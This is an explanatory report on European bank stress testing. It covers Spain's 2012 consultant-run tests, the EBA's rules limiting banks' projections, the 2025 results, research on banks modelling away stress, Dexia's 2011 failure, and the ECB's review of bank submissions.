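A central bank with its own model and the data to run it would not normally need outside help. But some Spanish banks had passed the European tests and then needed rescuing. Bankia, for example, passed in 2011 and needed major restructuring within months. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, which compares crisis tests in the US, the EU, Ireland and Spain, explains that supervisors lost credibility because of such failures and had to bring in outsiders. Ireland had done something similar in 2011, when its central bank ran the test with loan-loss estimates from a private firm, BlackRock Solutions.

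Consultants can have conflicts of interest too. Euromoney's *Spanish banks face up to €62 billion capital shortfall* reported that BlackRock was ruled out in Spain because it was expected to buy distressed banking assets there. Oliver Wyman, which got the job, had a strong business in the country. The June work cost €2 million, according to The Corner's *Bailout for Spain's banks sets €38-billion safety margin even in worse scenario*, a small sum next to the tens of billions the government might have had to borrow.

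The consultancies Roland Berger and Oliver Wyman both reported on 21 June, covering 14 banking groups with about 90% of the system's assets. Their adverse scenario had GDP falling by 4.1%, 2.1% and 0.3% in three successive years. The authorities thought this scenario had a probability of about 1%. Roland Berger put the capital need at €51 billion, and Oliver Wyman's estimate went as high as €62 billion. The Ministerio de Economía y Competitividad (2012) later confirmed this range in *Bank recapitalisation and restructuring process*.

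The two firms' estimates of capital need were similar, but their estimates of losses were not. A news article reposted by the blogger yosihikoyasuhito (2012) reported that Roland Berger estimated losses of €170 billion in the adverse scenario, while Oliver Wyman estimated between €250 billion and €270 billion. Capital need is losses minus whatever the banks can use to absorb them, so Roland Berger must have assumed the banks could absorb much less, or counted losses and the capacity to absorb them differently. Either way, the totals were similar partly because these differences cancelled out, so they were weaker confirmation of each other than they looked.

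### What 36 million loans added

The June analysis produced one total for the whole system, because the data were too coarse for reliable estimates of individual banks. For each type of loan, Oliver Wyman had applied the same loss rate to every bank. The authorities then hired the firm to do a second test, loan by loan, to find out which banks needed money.

The Banco de España supplied records of about 36 million loans, along with default histories going back to 1989. Six property firms valued about 1.7 million homes. Four audit firms checked samples of loan files, and none checked a bank it usually audited. Oliver Wyman's *Asset Quality Review and Bottom-Up Stress Test Exercise* (2012) puts the audit sample at more than 16,000 loans. The ministry counted more than 115,000 "operations" reviewed, evidently using a different definition.

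The audits partly filled the gap that the IMF had identified. Banks had renegotiated about 21% of their lending to small and medium-sized companies, and the share ranged from 2% to 66% across banks. Misclassification of defaulted loans as healthy was very rare in company lending, at 0.2% or less. Oliver Wyman raised its default estimates to reflect the auditors' findings.

In the adverse scenario, mortgage losses averaged 4.1% of balances but ranged from 2.1% to 12.5% across banks. A bank with €10 billion of mortgages would lose €410 million at the average rate, but the loan-level estimates would put its loss anywhere from €210 million to €1.25 billion.

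The data were too poor for a detailed estimate of loss given default on company and consumer loans, so Oliver Wyman kept its June approach and adjusted it for each bank's record of recoveries.

On 28 September, Oliver Wyman put the system's capital need at €59.3 billion. Including planned mergers reduced this to €57.3 billion, and tax effects reduced it to €53.7 billion. All three figures come from the same calculation, so it must be clear which one is being compared with another estimate. Nearly half of the final figure, €24.7 billion, was for Bankia. Seven of the 14 groups needed no extra capital.

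Oliver Wyman's breakdown of the adverse scenario, after mergers and before tax, shows why the results had to be bank by bank:

| € billion | Available across the system | Actually used against losses |
|---|---|---|
| Existing provisions | 110 | 110 |
| Guarantees on loans of rescued banks | 8 | 8 |
| Profits over three years | 61 | 59 |
| Capital above the threshold | 73 | 36 |
| Total | 252 | 213 |
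| Projected losses | 270 | 270 |
| Shortfall | 18 | 57 |

Spain's banks would have had a capital shortfall of €18 billion if they had been a single institution. The real need was more than three times as large, because Santander's spare capital could not cover a shortfall at Bankia.

### How far the three estimates can be compared

| | IMF | June consultants | September test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the models | Banco de España, on IMF guidelines | Oliver Wyman and Roland Berger | Oliver Wyman |
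| Banks | More than 96% of domestic assets | 14 groups, about 90% | Same 14 groups |
| Data | Supervisory data | Totals by type of loan | Individual loans, audits, valuations |
| Period | 2012–13 | 2012–14 | 2012–14 |
| GDP, adverse scenario | 5.7-point shock | Fall of 6.5% | Fall of 6.5% |
| Further fall in house prices | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| Core tier 1 threshold | 7% or 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Capital need | €37 billion or €45 billion | €51–62 billion | €59.3 billion |

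The last two columns are closely comparable because the banks, the loans and the scenario were the same. The September report states the 6% threshold, and its reconciliation shows almost the same amount of spare capital above the threshold in both tests, which suggests that June used 6% too. Projected losses of €270 billion were at the top of Oliver Wyman's June range. Part of that total came from a change in presentation, as Oliver Wyman had started to count about €12 billion of provisions on repossessed property separately, which raised losses and the means of absorbing them by the same amount.

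The loan-level work hardly changed the total. This could mean the June method was sound, but it isn't independent confirmation, since the same firm produced both estimates, using the same scenario and under the same authorities. The main gain was the breakdown by bank, which the government needed before it could decide which banks to rescue.

The IMF's estimate is much harder to explain. Its scenario was about as deep as the consultants', though a year shorter. The IMF also used a higher threshold and a wider sample, both of which should have raised its estimate, but its estimate was the lowest of the three.

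The IMF's two results allow a rough adjustment for the threshold. Raising it from 7% to 8% added €8 billion to the capital need. Lowering it from 7% to 6% would reduce the need by at most that much, because fewer banks are short of capital at a lower threshold. At 6%, the IMF's figure would therefore have been between €29 billion and €37 billion, at least €22 billion below September's €59.3 billion. The third year of recession, the allowance for renegotiated loans and a more pessimistic view of banks' future profits could all have contributed to the gap, but it is hard to say how much each did. The €37 billion, €40 billion and €59 billion reported in the press that year were estimates of different quantities.

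None of this shows that the September figure was right. *RMI PD for Spanish banking system remains high following independent stress test* (2012), from NUS RMI, a research institute in Singapore, pointed out that the adverse scenario had deposits falling by 3% a year, although they had fallen by 6.75% in the year to August. Euromoney's *NPL disparities spell trouble for Spanish lenders* reported that Nomura later found bad loans to be about 14% above the consultants' base-case projection but well below the adverse one. That suggests the September figure was of the right order of magnitude, though bad loans are not the same as losses.

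The effect of hiring outside consultants on confidence can't be separated from the effect of European financial support. In the six months after the September results, the cost of insuring Spanish government debt against default fell by 90 basis points and bank shares became less volatile. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* counts the test as a success. But in July European governments had agreed to lend Spain up to €100 billion for its banks, and in August the European Central Bank had announced its bond-buying programme. The cost of insurance fell about three times as much in the period after the June estimates, which overlaps with both events.

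### What "bottom-up" meant in Spain

The September test was bottom-up only in the sense that it started from individual loans. Oliver Wyman, not the banks, estimated the loan losses, using its own forecasting tool and mostly data from the Banco de España. Baudino and colleagues define "bottom-up" and "top-down" by who runs the models. By their definitions, the loss estimates were top-down, with the authority contracting out the modelling.

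The income side was closer to a constrained bottom-up test. Each bank submitted a business plan, and Oliver Wyman adjusted it to fit the scenario, the bank's track record and the market as a whole. For example, if a bank expected to double its market share, Oliver Wyman reduced the projection. It left assumptions it considered conservative unchanged, so its adjustments could only worsen a bank's results. The exercise as a whole is best classed as a hybrid, with a private firm in the authority's usual role.

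Using a private firm also separates tasks that usually go together. In the IMF's assessment, the IMF supplied a model and the guidelines, and the Banco de España ran the model. In September, Oliver Wyman supplied and ran the loss models, but a steering committee set the scenarios and the capital threshold, and an expert committee approved the main assumptions. The Banco de España, the economy ministry, the IMF and three European bodies sat on both committees.

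Oliver Wyman disclaims responsibility for the criteria, methods and assumptions, which it attributes to the Banco de España and the committees, and says it did not independently verify the data it received. Investors who trusted the result because an outsider produced it were therefore still relying on the Banco de España's data and, in part, its assumptions.

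## The European Banking Authority's test, run by banks under common rules

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an EU agency that writes common rules for banks and their supervisors but does not supervise any bank itself. Its test covers dozens of banks in 17 countries, so it relies far more on general rules than Oliver Wyman did in Spain, where the firm adjusted the banks' business plans one at a time. The EBA's rules limit in advance what banks may assume, for example about future costs or about borrowers who recover after a default.

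### Who does what

The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, writes the adverse scenario with the European Central Bank (ECB). The EBA's draft method for 2027 runs to more than 200 pages. The EBA also designs the templates that banks fill in and answers their questions.

The banks then run their models on the adverse scenario and a baseline. Their supervisors (the ECB for large euro area banks, national authorities elsewhere) collect the figures in three rounds and review them. Finally, the EBA publishes the results bank by bank.

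The test has no pass mark. Supervisors use the results in their regular review of each bank, where they set Pillar 2 guidance, the capital they expect a bank to hold on top of its legal requirements. They can weigh a result against other evidence, whereas the Federal Reserve's formula automatically turns a bank's projected loss of capital into a buffer.

With so many bodies involved, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for the test's severity. In an analysis for the European Parliament, *How demanding and consistent is the 2018 stress test design*, Haselmann and Wahrenburg (2018) found several mismatches between that year's economic scenario and the market price shocks that the EBA and the ECB derived from it. They suggested, only as a possible explanation, that regulators from different countries might have bargained to soften the test.

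### From the scenario to a bank's own loss figure

For loans, banks start from the accounting standard IFRS 9, which sorts loans into three stages. A healthy loan is in stage 1, and the bank must provide for the losses it expects over the next 12 months. If the risk of default has risen significantly, the loan moves to stage 2, and the bank must provide for losses over the loan's remaining life. Loans in stage 3 are, broadly, those already in default.

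Suppose a bank has a loan of 100 with five years left, a PD of 1% a year and an LGD of 40%. In stage 1, the provision is 0.4. If the scenario raises the PD to 3% a year and the loan moves to stage 2, the chance of default over five years is about 14% and the provision rises to about 5.65. The bank records a loss of 5.25 even though the borrower has not missed a payment.

To project losses, a bank estimates how the scenario would change the rates at which loans move between stages, and how much it would lose on loans that default. The templates then calculate the provisions. Banks must assume they know the whole scenario in advance, so they book much of the loss early. In 2025, they projected credit losses of €188 billion in the first year, €108 billion in the second and €99 billion in the third.

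Each bank uses its own estimates of PD and LGD, and its own accounting criteria for deciding when a loan has become risky enough for stage 2. In 2018, the EBA and the ECB also gave banks benchmark figures for important types of loan, country by country. According to Haselmann and Wahrenburg, a bank whose estimates were harsher than the benchmark had to keep its own estimates. A bank with milder estimates had to convince its supervisor that its loans were safer, or use the benchmark.

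The authorities showed these benchmarks to the banks but did not publish them or let the banks share them. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, had refused to tell any bank more about its test than the public knew. Haselmann and Wahrenburg argue that this secrecy, together with the variety of banks' models, weakened the credibility of the results. An investor comparing two banks could see neither their models nor the benchmarks the authorities had used to judge them.

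Letting banks run the models should bring in their knowledge of their own borrowers, but many have limited modelling capacity. In 2025, the EBA asked banks to break down their corporate loan losses by industry. The EBA's *2025 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2025) reports that, for the average industry, only 15 of the 64 banks used statistical models to project probabilities of default for more than half of their lending, and only 12 did so for loss given default. Banks that used models more tended to project higher losses in the industries that the scenario hit hardest. A bank can therefore produce a mild result without intending to, because it lacks a good model.

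### What each rule blocks

The draft method for 2027 starts from banks' positions at the end of 2026 and covers the following three years. Most of its rules limit how far a bank can project higher income or lower losses, but leave it free to be more pessimistic.

The cost rule is the simplest. Banks cannot project administrative and most other running costs below their 2026 level, apart from exchange-rate adjustments and a few exceptions. Suppose the invented bank, whose own model gave a final CET1 ratio of 13.22%, plans to cut its annual costs by 0.3 from the first year. Over three years it would save 0.9, raising its final ratio to 14.12% and leaving it with more capital after a severe recession than before. The rule disallows the saving, so the ratio returns to 13.22%.

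Almost any bank could promise such cuts. A bank may well be able to make them, but an outsider cannot easily check whether it would do so in a recession. The EBA also bars banks from using efficiency savings to offset rising costs in their models.

The exceptions cover unusual costs in the starting year, which would otherwise count again in each year of the scenario. A bank that paid for layoffs in 2026 can ask to leave out the severance payments, but it can't count the salaries it will save, and it has to show that the cost will not recur. Although the rule is simple, applying it takes a good deal of case-by-case judgement. In 2025, the authorities accepted 39 of the banks' 71 requests, which raised the combined CET1 ratio by 17 basis points.

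Another rule bars banks from assuming that defaulted loans will return to health, which is known as a cure. Some borrowers do recover, but a bank that assumed many cures could release the money it had set aside for those loans. Without the rule, the invented bank would gain 0.76 if it expected to recover a fifth of its 3.78 of loan losses this way. A bank can still benefit from preventing defaults, since its own PD may reflect early contact with late payers, like Bank B's in the mortgage example.

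Risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the ratio, cannot fall below their starting level, even if the bank's models would produce lower risk weights or smaller exposures. Without this floor, a fall from 100 to 95 would raise the invented bank's ratio to 13.92% with no new capital. The floor applies separately to assets weighted with internal models and those weighted with standard percentages, so a rise in one group cannot offset a fall in the other.

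The last of the four rules limits projected client revenues, which a trading bank earns from buying and selling on customers' behalf. Customers often trade more when markets are volatile, so a bank can plausibly project higher revenues in a crisis. The EBA caps the projection for each year at 80% of the average over the past three years. If the invented bank had earned an average of 0.5 a year and projected 0.6 a year, the cap would cut the projection to 0.4 a year, a reduction of 0.6 over the three-year scenario.

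| Rule | Projection it blocks | Final ratio without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stay at or above the starting year | Savings from planned cuts | 14.12% | 13.22% |
| No cures of defaulted loans | Borrowers recover and provisions come back | 13.98% | 13.22% |
| Risk-weighted assets stay at or above the starting level | A smaller denominator | 13.92% | 13.22% |
| Client revenues capped at 80% of the recent average | A trading boom in the crisis | 13.82% | 13.22% |

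Each row changes only one assumption. If all four changed at once, the invented bank would finish at 16.29%, more than two points above its starting ratio.

But the supervisor's model in the same example gave a final ratio of 11.24%. The four rules do not reduce this 1.98-point gap, because it comes entirely from the bank's PD of 3% and LGD of 35%, which the rules do not limit. Caps and floors work best on items with an obvious reference point, such as last year's costs. Loan losses in a recession have none, so the EBA relies on banks' models and on supervisors' review of them.

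Some rules reward banks for modelling. A bank that models its dividend income must assume a fall of at least 25% over the adverse scenario, while one that chooses not to must assume a fall of 50%. The EBA prescribes other items almost completely, including fee income, interest margins and losses on some government debt.

### The 2025 results

The latest completed test covered 64 banks with about 75% of EU bank assets. In the adverse scenario, EU output fell by 6.3% between 2024 and 2027, unemployment rose by 5.8 percentage points and share prices fell by 50% in the first year. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 15.8% to 12.1%, a drop of 370 basis points, compared with 479 basis points in the 2023 test.

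| Effect on the combined CET1 ratio, 2024–27 | Basis points |
|---|---|
| Interest, fees and other income, minus costs | +509 |
| Credit losses | −437 |
| Market losses, after client revenues | −108 |
| Operational losses | −61 |
| Dividends and other payouts | −64 |
| Taxes and other items | −95 |
| Growth in risk-weighted assets | −116 |
| Total | −370 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding. Risk-weighted assets grew by 9.6%, so the floor on them did not determine the result for the banks as a group.

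The EBA (2025) reported credit, market and operational losses of €547 billion. The ECB's figure of €628 billion for the same year covers a different sample, since supervisors can run the test on more banks than the EBA includes. Credit losses made up €394 billion of the EBA's total, up from €347 billion in 2023. Depletion was still smaller than in 2023 because the banks started with higher income. They projected €945 billion of net interest income and €416 billion of fee income over the three years. If both had been a tenth lower, depletion would have been about 150 basis points larger, before tax.

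Banks projected €183 billion of immediate losses on their trading positions and other holdings at market value, then reduced this to €98 billion over three years by counting client revenues, which the test caps. The banks with the largest trading businesses offset up to 80% of their immediate losses this way. As a result, market losses lowered their capital ratios by an average of 60 basis points, compared with 131 for banks with moderate market exposure and 112 for those with the least. Large dealers may earn such revenues in a crisis, but their apparent safety depends heavily on the assumption that customers would keep trading with them.

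Results varied widely between banks. One bank's ratio rose by 106 basis points over the scenario, and another's fell by 1,263. No bank fell below its CET1 requirement.

### Do banks flatter their results?

The ECB (2019) has acknowledged the frequent criticism that this design lets banks "game" the test. Two groups of economists have investigated this claim using the EBA's published results and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

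In *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) compared banks' projections with what happened later. They could not compare projected losses directly with actual ones because the adverse scenario almost never comes true. They used each bank's projections to estimate how sensitive its losses were to the economy, then applied that sensitivity to the economy's actual path.

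Suppose a bank projects losses of 0.5% of its loans if the economy grows by 1%, and 2% if it shrinks by 2%. Together, these projections imply that each percentage point of lower growth raises losses by 0.5% of loans. If growth turns out to be zero, they imply losses of 1%, which researchers can check against the bank's accounts. The actual method is more elaborate but follows the same logic.

Philippon and colleagues found that the tests were informative and unbiased on average. The banks' projections predicted actual losses well, and they also predicted how bank shares moved on economic news. For the EU as a whole, the economists found no bias related to a bank's size or ownership, but they found some evidence that banks underestimated their exposures in countries whose banking systems were already weak.

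In *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), the Federal Reserve economists Niepmann and Stebunovs used a similar method to compare the 2014 and 2016 tests. A bank's projected losses can change between tests because the scenario, its loans or its model changes. They estimated what each bank would have projected in 2016 with its 2014 model, allowing for changes in the riskiness of its loans, and attributed the rest of the difference to the new model.

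For example, suppose a bank projected losses of 2% in 2014, and its old model would give 3% under the harsher 2016 scenario. If the bank reports 2.2% in 2016, the scenario added 1 percentage point and the change of model removed 0.8.

They found that the banks whose losses would have risen most because of the new scenario also had the largest reductions from model changes, so reported losses changed less between the two tests than the scenarios implied. The effect was stronger at banks that relied more on internal models to set their capital requirements. Model changes also helped explain why investors reacted differently to different banks' results.

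In *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, a summary for a wider audience, Niepmann and Stebunovs describe this as banks "manipulating the results". Kok (2018), an ECB economist, summarises the charge in a response, *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, as banks systematically changing their models to minimise losses. The pattern fits that charge, and banks with more internal models had more opportunity to make such changes.

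But the data do not show why a bank changed its model. It may have had better data by 2016, or its supervisor may have asked for a change. Statistical error could also produce some of the pattern. If the economists overestimated a bank's sensitivity in 2014 by chance, they would also overestimate what its old model would have projected in 2016. A normal projection in 2016 would then look like a convenient reduction.

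Both studies can be right, partly because they cover different tests. Niepmann and Stebunovs point out that the backtest used the 2011 and 2014 exercises, while their own work looks at the change from 2014 to 2016. Banks could have submitted reasonable projections in 2014 and more flattering ones two years later, after they had seen how the test worked. The average projection can also be unbiased even if some banks project too few losses, as long as others project too many.

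The backtest also has trouble detecting bias in projections for severe conditions, which matter most for capital. Suppose the bank in the earlier example understates its losses in the adverse scenario, projecting that they rise by 0.35% of loans for each point of lost growth when the true figure is 0.5%. If growth comes in one point below the baseline, actual losses exceed the prediction by only 0.15% of loans, which is easy to miss because losses also vary for other reasons. In a recession six points below the baseline, the error is 0.9% of loans. With loans of 120, that is more than 1 percentage point of the bank's CET1 ratio. After the 2014 test, the EU economy grew, so the outcomes that researchers could check were far from the adverse scenario.

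Both studies also use published figures, which already reflect the caps, the floors and the supervisors' review. The finding of no average bias is therefore evidence about the whole system, but little evidence of what banks would submit if nobody checked them.

In a small direct check, the EBA later compared the fines and customer compensation that banks projected in the 2023 baseline with their actual losses in 2023 and 2024. The projections were generally accurate for the first year but tended to be too low for the second. The underestimates could reflect wishful thinking or honest error, since large misconduct cases are hard to predict.

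### Dexia in 2011

The most famous failure of a European stress test, which had less to do with banks' models, involved Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that lent heavily to local governments. Dexia passed the EBA's first test, published in July 2011, with a core tier 1 ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, about twice the pass mark of 5% then in force. That October, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

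Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and during 2011 lenders became unwilling to renew it because they worried about the bank's large holdings of debt from Greece and other troubled governments. The stress test measured whether a bank would have enough capital after a recession, not whether it could find enough cash when its lenders left. A supervisor running its own capital models would have missed this danger too.

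The scenario was also mild on the risk that worried lenders. It did not include a government default, although Greece was already in serious difficulty. Within weeks of Dexia's rescue, European leaders had agreed with private holders of Greek bonds that they would lose 50% of face value. The authorities wrote the scenario, so the banks had no say in this part of the test.

The treatment of government bonds made the omission worse. Banks had to apply falls in market prices only to bonds they held for trading. For bonds they meant to keep, they estimated losses from default, as they would for a loan. Suppose the invented bank also holds 30 of government bonds and their market price falls by 20%. If it has to recognise the fall, it loses 6, and its CET1 ratio falls by 6 percentage points. If it applies a PD of 1% a year and an LGD of 40%, it loses only 0.36 over three years. The difference of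 5.64 points is far larger than the 1.98 points between the bank's model and the supervisor's.

Government bonds also generally had a risk weight of zero under EU rules, so a bank could buy more of them without lowering its capital ratio. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, which compares official stress tests with assessments from market data, supports the view that such weights were a bigger problem than the loss projections. The projected losses matched the market-based assessments well and were a good guide to actual losses, but the required capital was too low because it depended on regulatory risk weights. The study found that this left banks short of capital, especially during the European sovereign debt crisis.

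Banks' own models may still have contributed. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research that the worst banks performed best in the European tests, above all in 2011. Optimistic bank models could explain this, but so could those banks holding a lot of bonds that the common rules treated as safe. A top-down test with the same scenario, bond rules and risk weights might well have passed Dexia too, so Dexia's result is poor evidence on who should run the models.

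The EBA has since closed part of this gap. For bonds that banks carry at market value, the 2025 test applied the fall in prices directly, and banks projected losses of €55 billion on holdings of €971 billion. For bonds they intend to keep and carry at cost, the EBA prescribes default losses for selected countries. A bank still does not have to recognise the full fall in the market price of those bonds, so how it classifies them can affect its result.

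## How the European Central Bank checks what banks submit

The EBA's caps and floors do not limit a bank's PD and LGD, so the credibility of its projected loan losses depends mostly on quality assurance. The ECB does this for the euro-area banks it supervises directly, and in 2025 it reviewed 96 of them. Of these, 51 took part in the EBA's test. The ECB tested the other 45, which are smaller, in parallel, using the same scenario and a slightly simplified method.

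### Three rounds of submissions

In the 2016 test, each bank filled in 35 templates and sent the first version in April, and the ECB finished its review by the end of July. According to *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021), the ECB starts with automatic checks of data quality, which can catch errors such as a total that does not match its parts. Software then compares each bank's projections with the ECB's own and flags any that differ materially. ECB staff review the flags and send the bank only those they consider meaningful.

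Mirza and Zochowski (2017), in *Macroprudential policy analysis and tools*, describe three groups that contributed to the review in 2016. One ran the ECB's top-down models. Another compared each bank with its peers, using national authorities' knowledge of their own countries. The third was each bank's Joint Supervisory Team, the staff who supervise it all year.

Each group can miss things that the others would notice. If every bank in a country is too optimistic about its mortgages, none stands out from its peers, but a model fitted to past recessions may still show the problem. But the model has no information about a bank's unusual borrowers, whom the supervisory team may know well.

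After the first round, the bank receives a report on its flags and must "comply or explain". It can change a figure, or defend it with data and an explanation of how its model works. The ECB makes the final decision. If a material gap remains in the last round and the ECB finds the explanation insufficient, it asks the bank to adopt the supervisor's view.

Challenger models are meant to check banks' figures, but in the last round a model's estimate can replace the bank's figure. The published results are therefore less purely the banks' own than "bottom-up" suggests. Kok, Müller and Pancaro (2019), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks’ risk-taking*, call them a hybrid of the banks' submissions and the supervisors' adjustments.

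### A flag on the invented bank

The invented bank projected loan losses of 3.78 over three years. Suppose the ECB's models estimate losses of between 4.5 and 6.0 for a bank like this one. The bank's figure is below that range, so the ECB flags it.

The bank could defend 3.78 by showing that its borrowers defaulted less often than other banks' borrowers in the last recession. Records from good years alone would not help much, because the ECB is asking how the loans would perform in a bad year. If the bank cannot justify its figure, its result depends on where in the range the figure ends up.

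| Outcome of the review | Loan losses | Final CET1 ratio | Capital depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ECB accepts the bank's figure | 3.78 | 13.22% | 0.78 points |
| The bank moves to the bottom of the range | 4.5 | 12.5% | 1.5 points |
| The bank moves to the supervisor's estimate from the earlier example | 5.76 | 11.24% | 2.76 points |
| The bank moves to the top of the range | 6.0 | 11.0% | 3.0 points |

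Moving to 4.5 lowers the ratio by 0.72 points and nearly doubles the depletion. But if the bank's true losses would be 5.76, it has still understated them by 1.26 and faces no further flags. A bank that expects to settle at the bottom of the range therefore loses little by first submitting a figure below it.

A narrower range would leave less room for this, but it would also flag more banks whose loans really are safer than average.

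The table makes the effect on the bank's capital look more exact than it is. The ECB places each bank in one of several buckets according to its largest capital depletion, and each bucket has a range of Pillar 2 guidance. The supervisory team then sets the bank's guidance, normally within that range. The extra 0.72 points could move the invented bank into a higher bucket or make no difference.

### Where the ECB's own figure comes from

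The ECB's challenger models began as tools to support the EU-wide tests. According to VoxEU's *Macroprudential stress tests* (2017), ECB staff developed them into a larger toolkit called STAMP€. Dees, Henry and Martin present the toolkit in their book *STAMP€* (2017). A working group of European central banks and supervisors later refined the methods, adding new data and validating the models.

A typical model of this kind estimates how default rates for one type of loan in one country have moved with the economy. Suppose 1% of similar borrowers default in a normal year, and the rate has risen by 0.6 percentage points for each extra point of unemployment. If the scenario raises unemployment by 5 points, the model projects a PD of 4%, the supervisor's estimate for the invented bank.

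The relationship between unemployment and defaults is an estimate, often based on only one or two severe recessions. A modeller who used different years of data, or included house prices, might get a different answer. So comparing a bank with a range makes more sense than comparing it with a single figure.

The models need the scenario, a history of defaults, and each bank's starting position, which the ECB has from regular supervisory reports. The ECB can therefore run them without the banks' help, as it has in desktop exercises it calls vulnerability analyses. After the 2025 test, de Guindos wrote that the ECB's top-down work on risks outside that test had found "some pockets of vulnerability" in a generally resilient banking system.

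Top-down models often use less granular data than the banks' own, as Kok, Müller and Pancaro point out, so they can treat two quite different portfolios as the same. In Spain's 2012 loan-level test, the worst bank's mortgage loss rate was about six times the best bank's. A challenger model that applied the average loss rate to every bank would have flagged the safest bank and missed the riskiest.

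The supervisory data also cover only a short period. When Kok and colleagues studied the 2016 test, they could not go back further than 2015 because too little data existed. Longer national records of defaults help, but they don't show how a particular bank's borrowers behaved in an earlier crisis.

### Banks' figures before the review

Niepmann and Stebunovs could use only published results to study model changes between 2014 and 2016. Kok and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2019 with the ECB's confidential data on 85 banks, including smaller ones outside the EBA's test.

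They found the same pattern, with model changes offsetting the harsher scenario. The effect was stronger among the banks in the EBA's test, presumably because those banks relied more on internal models. The pattern also largely held in the banks' submissions before any supervisory adjustment.

The pattern appears both before and after the 2016 review, so the review evidently did not remove it, although it may have raised the overall level of projected losses. The economists caution that the test data come only every two years, which is too rarely to model well how losses build up over time. They also caution that they cannot rule out innocent reasons for the model changes.

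Even the original submissions don't show what banks would report if nobody checked. A bank that knows the ECB will review its figures may prepare them more carefully, or it may submit low ones because it expects the ECB to raise them.

### Whether the scrutiny makes banks safer

Kok, Müller, Ongena and Pancaro asked whether banks took less risk after going through the 2016 review. They compared 63 banks that took part in the test with 69 that did not, using quarterly data from 2015 and 2017. They measured risk by the average risk weight on a bank's credit exposures, which would fall if the bank moved from risky company loans to safer mortgages.

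Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two groups instead of their levels. For example, if the average risk weight fell from 40% to 35% at tested banks and from 45% to 44% at untested ones, the method would attribute the extra 4-point fall to the test. This is reasonable only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The authors found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the test.

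The study found that tested banks reduced their average risk weight by 4.2 percentage points more than untested banks, after allowing for size, capital, profitability and conditions in each country. That is about a fifth of the standard deviation among the tested banks. The result also held for exposures whose risk weights come from standard percentages, so banks did not produce it just by adjusting their internal models.

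To test whether the review itself was responsible, the economists counted the credit risk flags each bank received. Banks with more flags than the median reduced their average risk weight by 5.6 points more than other tested banks. Longer discussions were also associated with a reduction about 2.5 points larger, but this result was weaker and disappeared when the economists accounted for the number of flags. The amount of capital at stake in the flags made a clear difference only after they limited the influence of one extreme case.

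Kok, Müller and colleagues found no evidence that the risk reduction came from higher capital guidance or from the publication of results. In the published version of their paper (2023), they also report that the scrutiny reduced risk only at banks with a strong risk management culture, so it may have the least effect at the banks where supervisors need it most.

The main difficulty is that the ECB did not choose the tested banks at random. They had average assets of €287 billion, against €8.8 billion for the untested banks. The effect remained when the sample excluded the smallest untested banks and the largest tested ones, but it lost significance when the only tested banks in the sample were the 15 smallest. The ECB also supervised the tested banks directly, while national authorities supervised nearly all the others. Anything else the ECB did with the banks it supervised in those years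 could therefore look like an effect of the stress test.

The comparison among tested banks avoids this problem, and there too the banks with more flags cut their average risk weight by about 4 points more. Flags are not random either, but riskier banks did not receive more of them, and the result held after allowing for size, recent loan growth and use of internal models. The study could not rule out every other difference between banks, such as how closely a supervisory team was already watching them.

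It is also unclear how much safer the tested banks became. Market-based estimates of their chance of default fell relative to those of other banks, but their leverage and share of bad loans did not change significantly. Their average risk weight seems to have fallen more because they added low-risk assets than because they cut risky ones, although neither change was statistically significant on its own.

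The finding gives little information about how accurate the test is. Kok and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a more top-down approach might reduce the harm from banks understating their weaknesses. The benefit also isn't unique to tests that banks run, since the paper cites several studies in which American banks reduced risk after the Federal Reserve's tests.

### The 2025 submissions

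In *2025 stress test of euro area banks*, the ECB judged the submissions to be of "sufficient quality" overall. But it found that many banks still had deficient information systems and trouble combining their risk data, and that some had weak models. Banks had also made extensive manual adjustments to their credit risk models because the models performed poorly in the unusual economy of recent years. The ECB does not object to such adjustments in principle but warned that they may have made the results less sensitive to risk.

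That year the ECB also tightened its review of submissions it considered not prudent enough. It made short visits to selected banks during the review and said that some might face longer inspections of their stress testing afterwards. On a visit, supervisors can question the people who built a model, which is much harder through templates and written replies.

The ECB scores banks on four levels for how well they handle the data requirements and how responsive they are, according to its *Frequently asked questions on the 2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025). Supervisory teams add their own judgement of each bank's performance over the rounds. Poor performance can influence the bank's Pillar 2 requirement, which is legally binding, while a large projected capital loss mainly affects its Pillar 2 guidance.

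These incentives are sensible because they give a bank less reason to hide a bad result and more reason to submit a careful one. They are less effective against a bank that submits clean data on time and answers every question promptly but has chosen an optimistic model.

### Do banks end up with the supervisor's number?

Repeated challenge may destroy the firm-specific information that the design is meant to collect. If a bank has to change its figure whenever it differs from the ECB's, the final result contains little that the ECB's own model could not have produced with much less work for both sides.

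How serious this is depends on whether banks with good reasons for their figures can defend them. Suppose two banks hold loans that look the same on paper, and both submit losses of 3.78. One would lose that amount because it contacts late payers early, while the other would lose 5.76.

| | Careful lender | Optimistic bank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True losses | 3.78 | 5.76 | 1.98 |
| Losses both banks submit | 3.78 | 3.78 | 0 |
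| After review, if neither can justify its figure | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| After review, if the careful lender proves its case | 3.78 | 4.5 | 0.72 |

Without a review, an outsider cannot tell the banks apart. If both banks accept 4.5, the outsider still cannot tell them apart, and the careful lender now looks worse than it is. The review reveals some of the difference only if the careful lender proves its case.

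The bank may not bother to gather the evidence. Doing so takes staff time, and if the extra 0.72 points would not change its bucket, the bank gains nothing in capital guidance. It may also worry that a long argument will look unresponsive. By the next test, it will have a good idea of what the ECB considers normal and could adjust its model to produce 4.5 from the start. The ECB would then see no flag and have no reason to ask about the bank's work with late payers.

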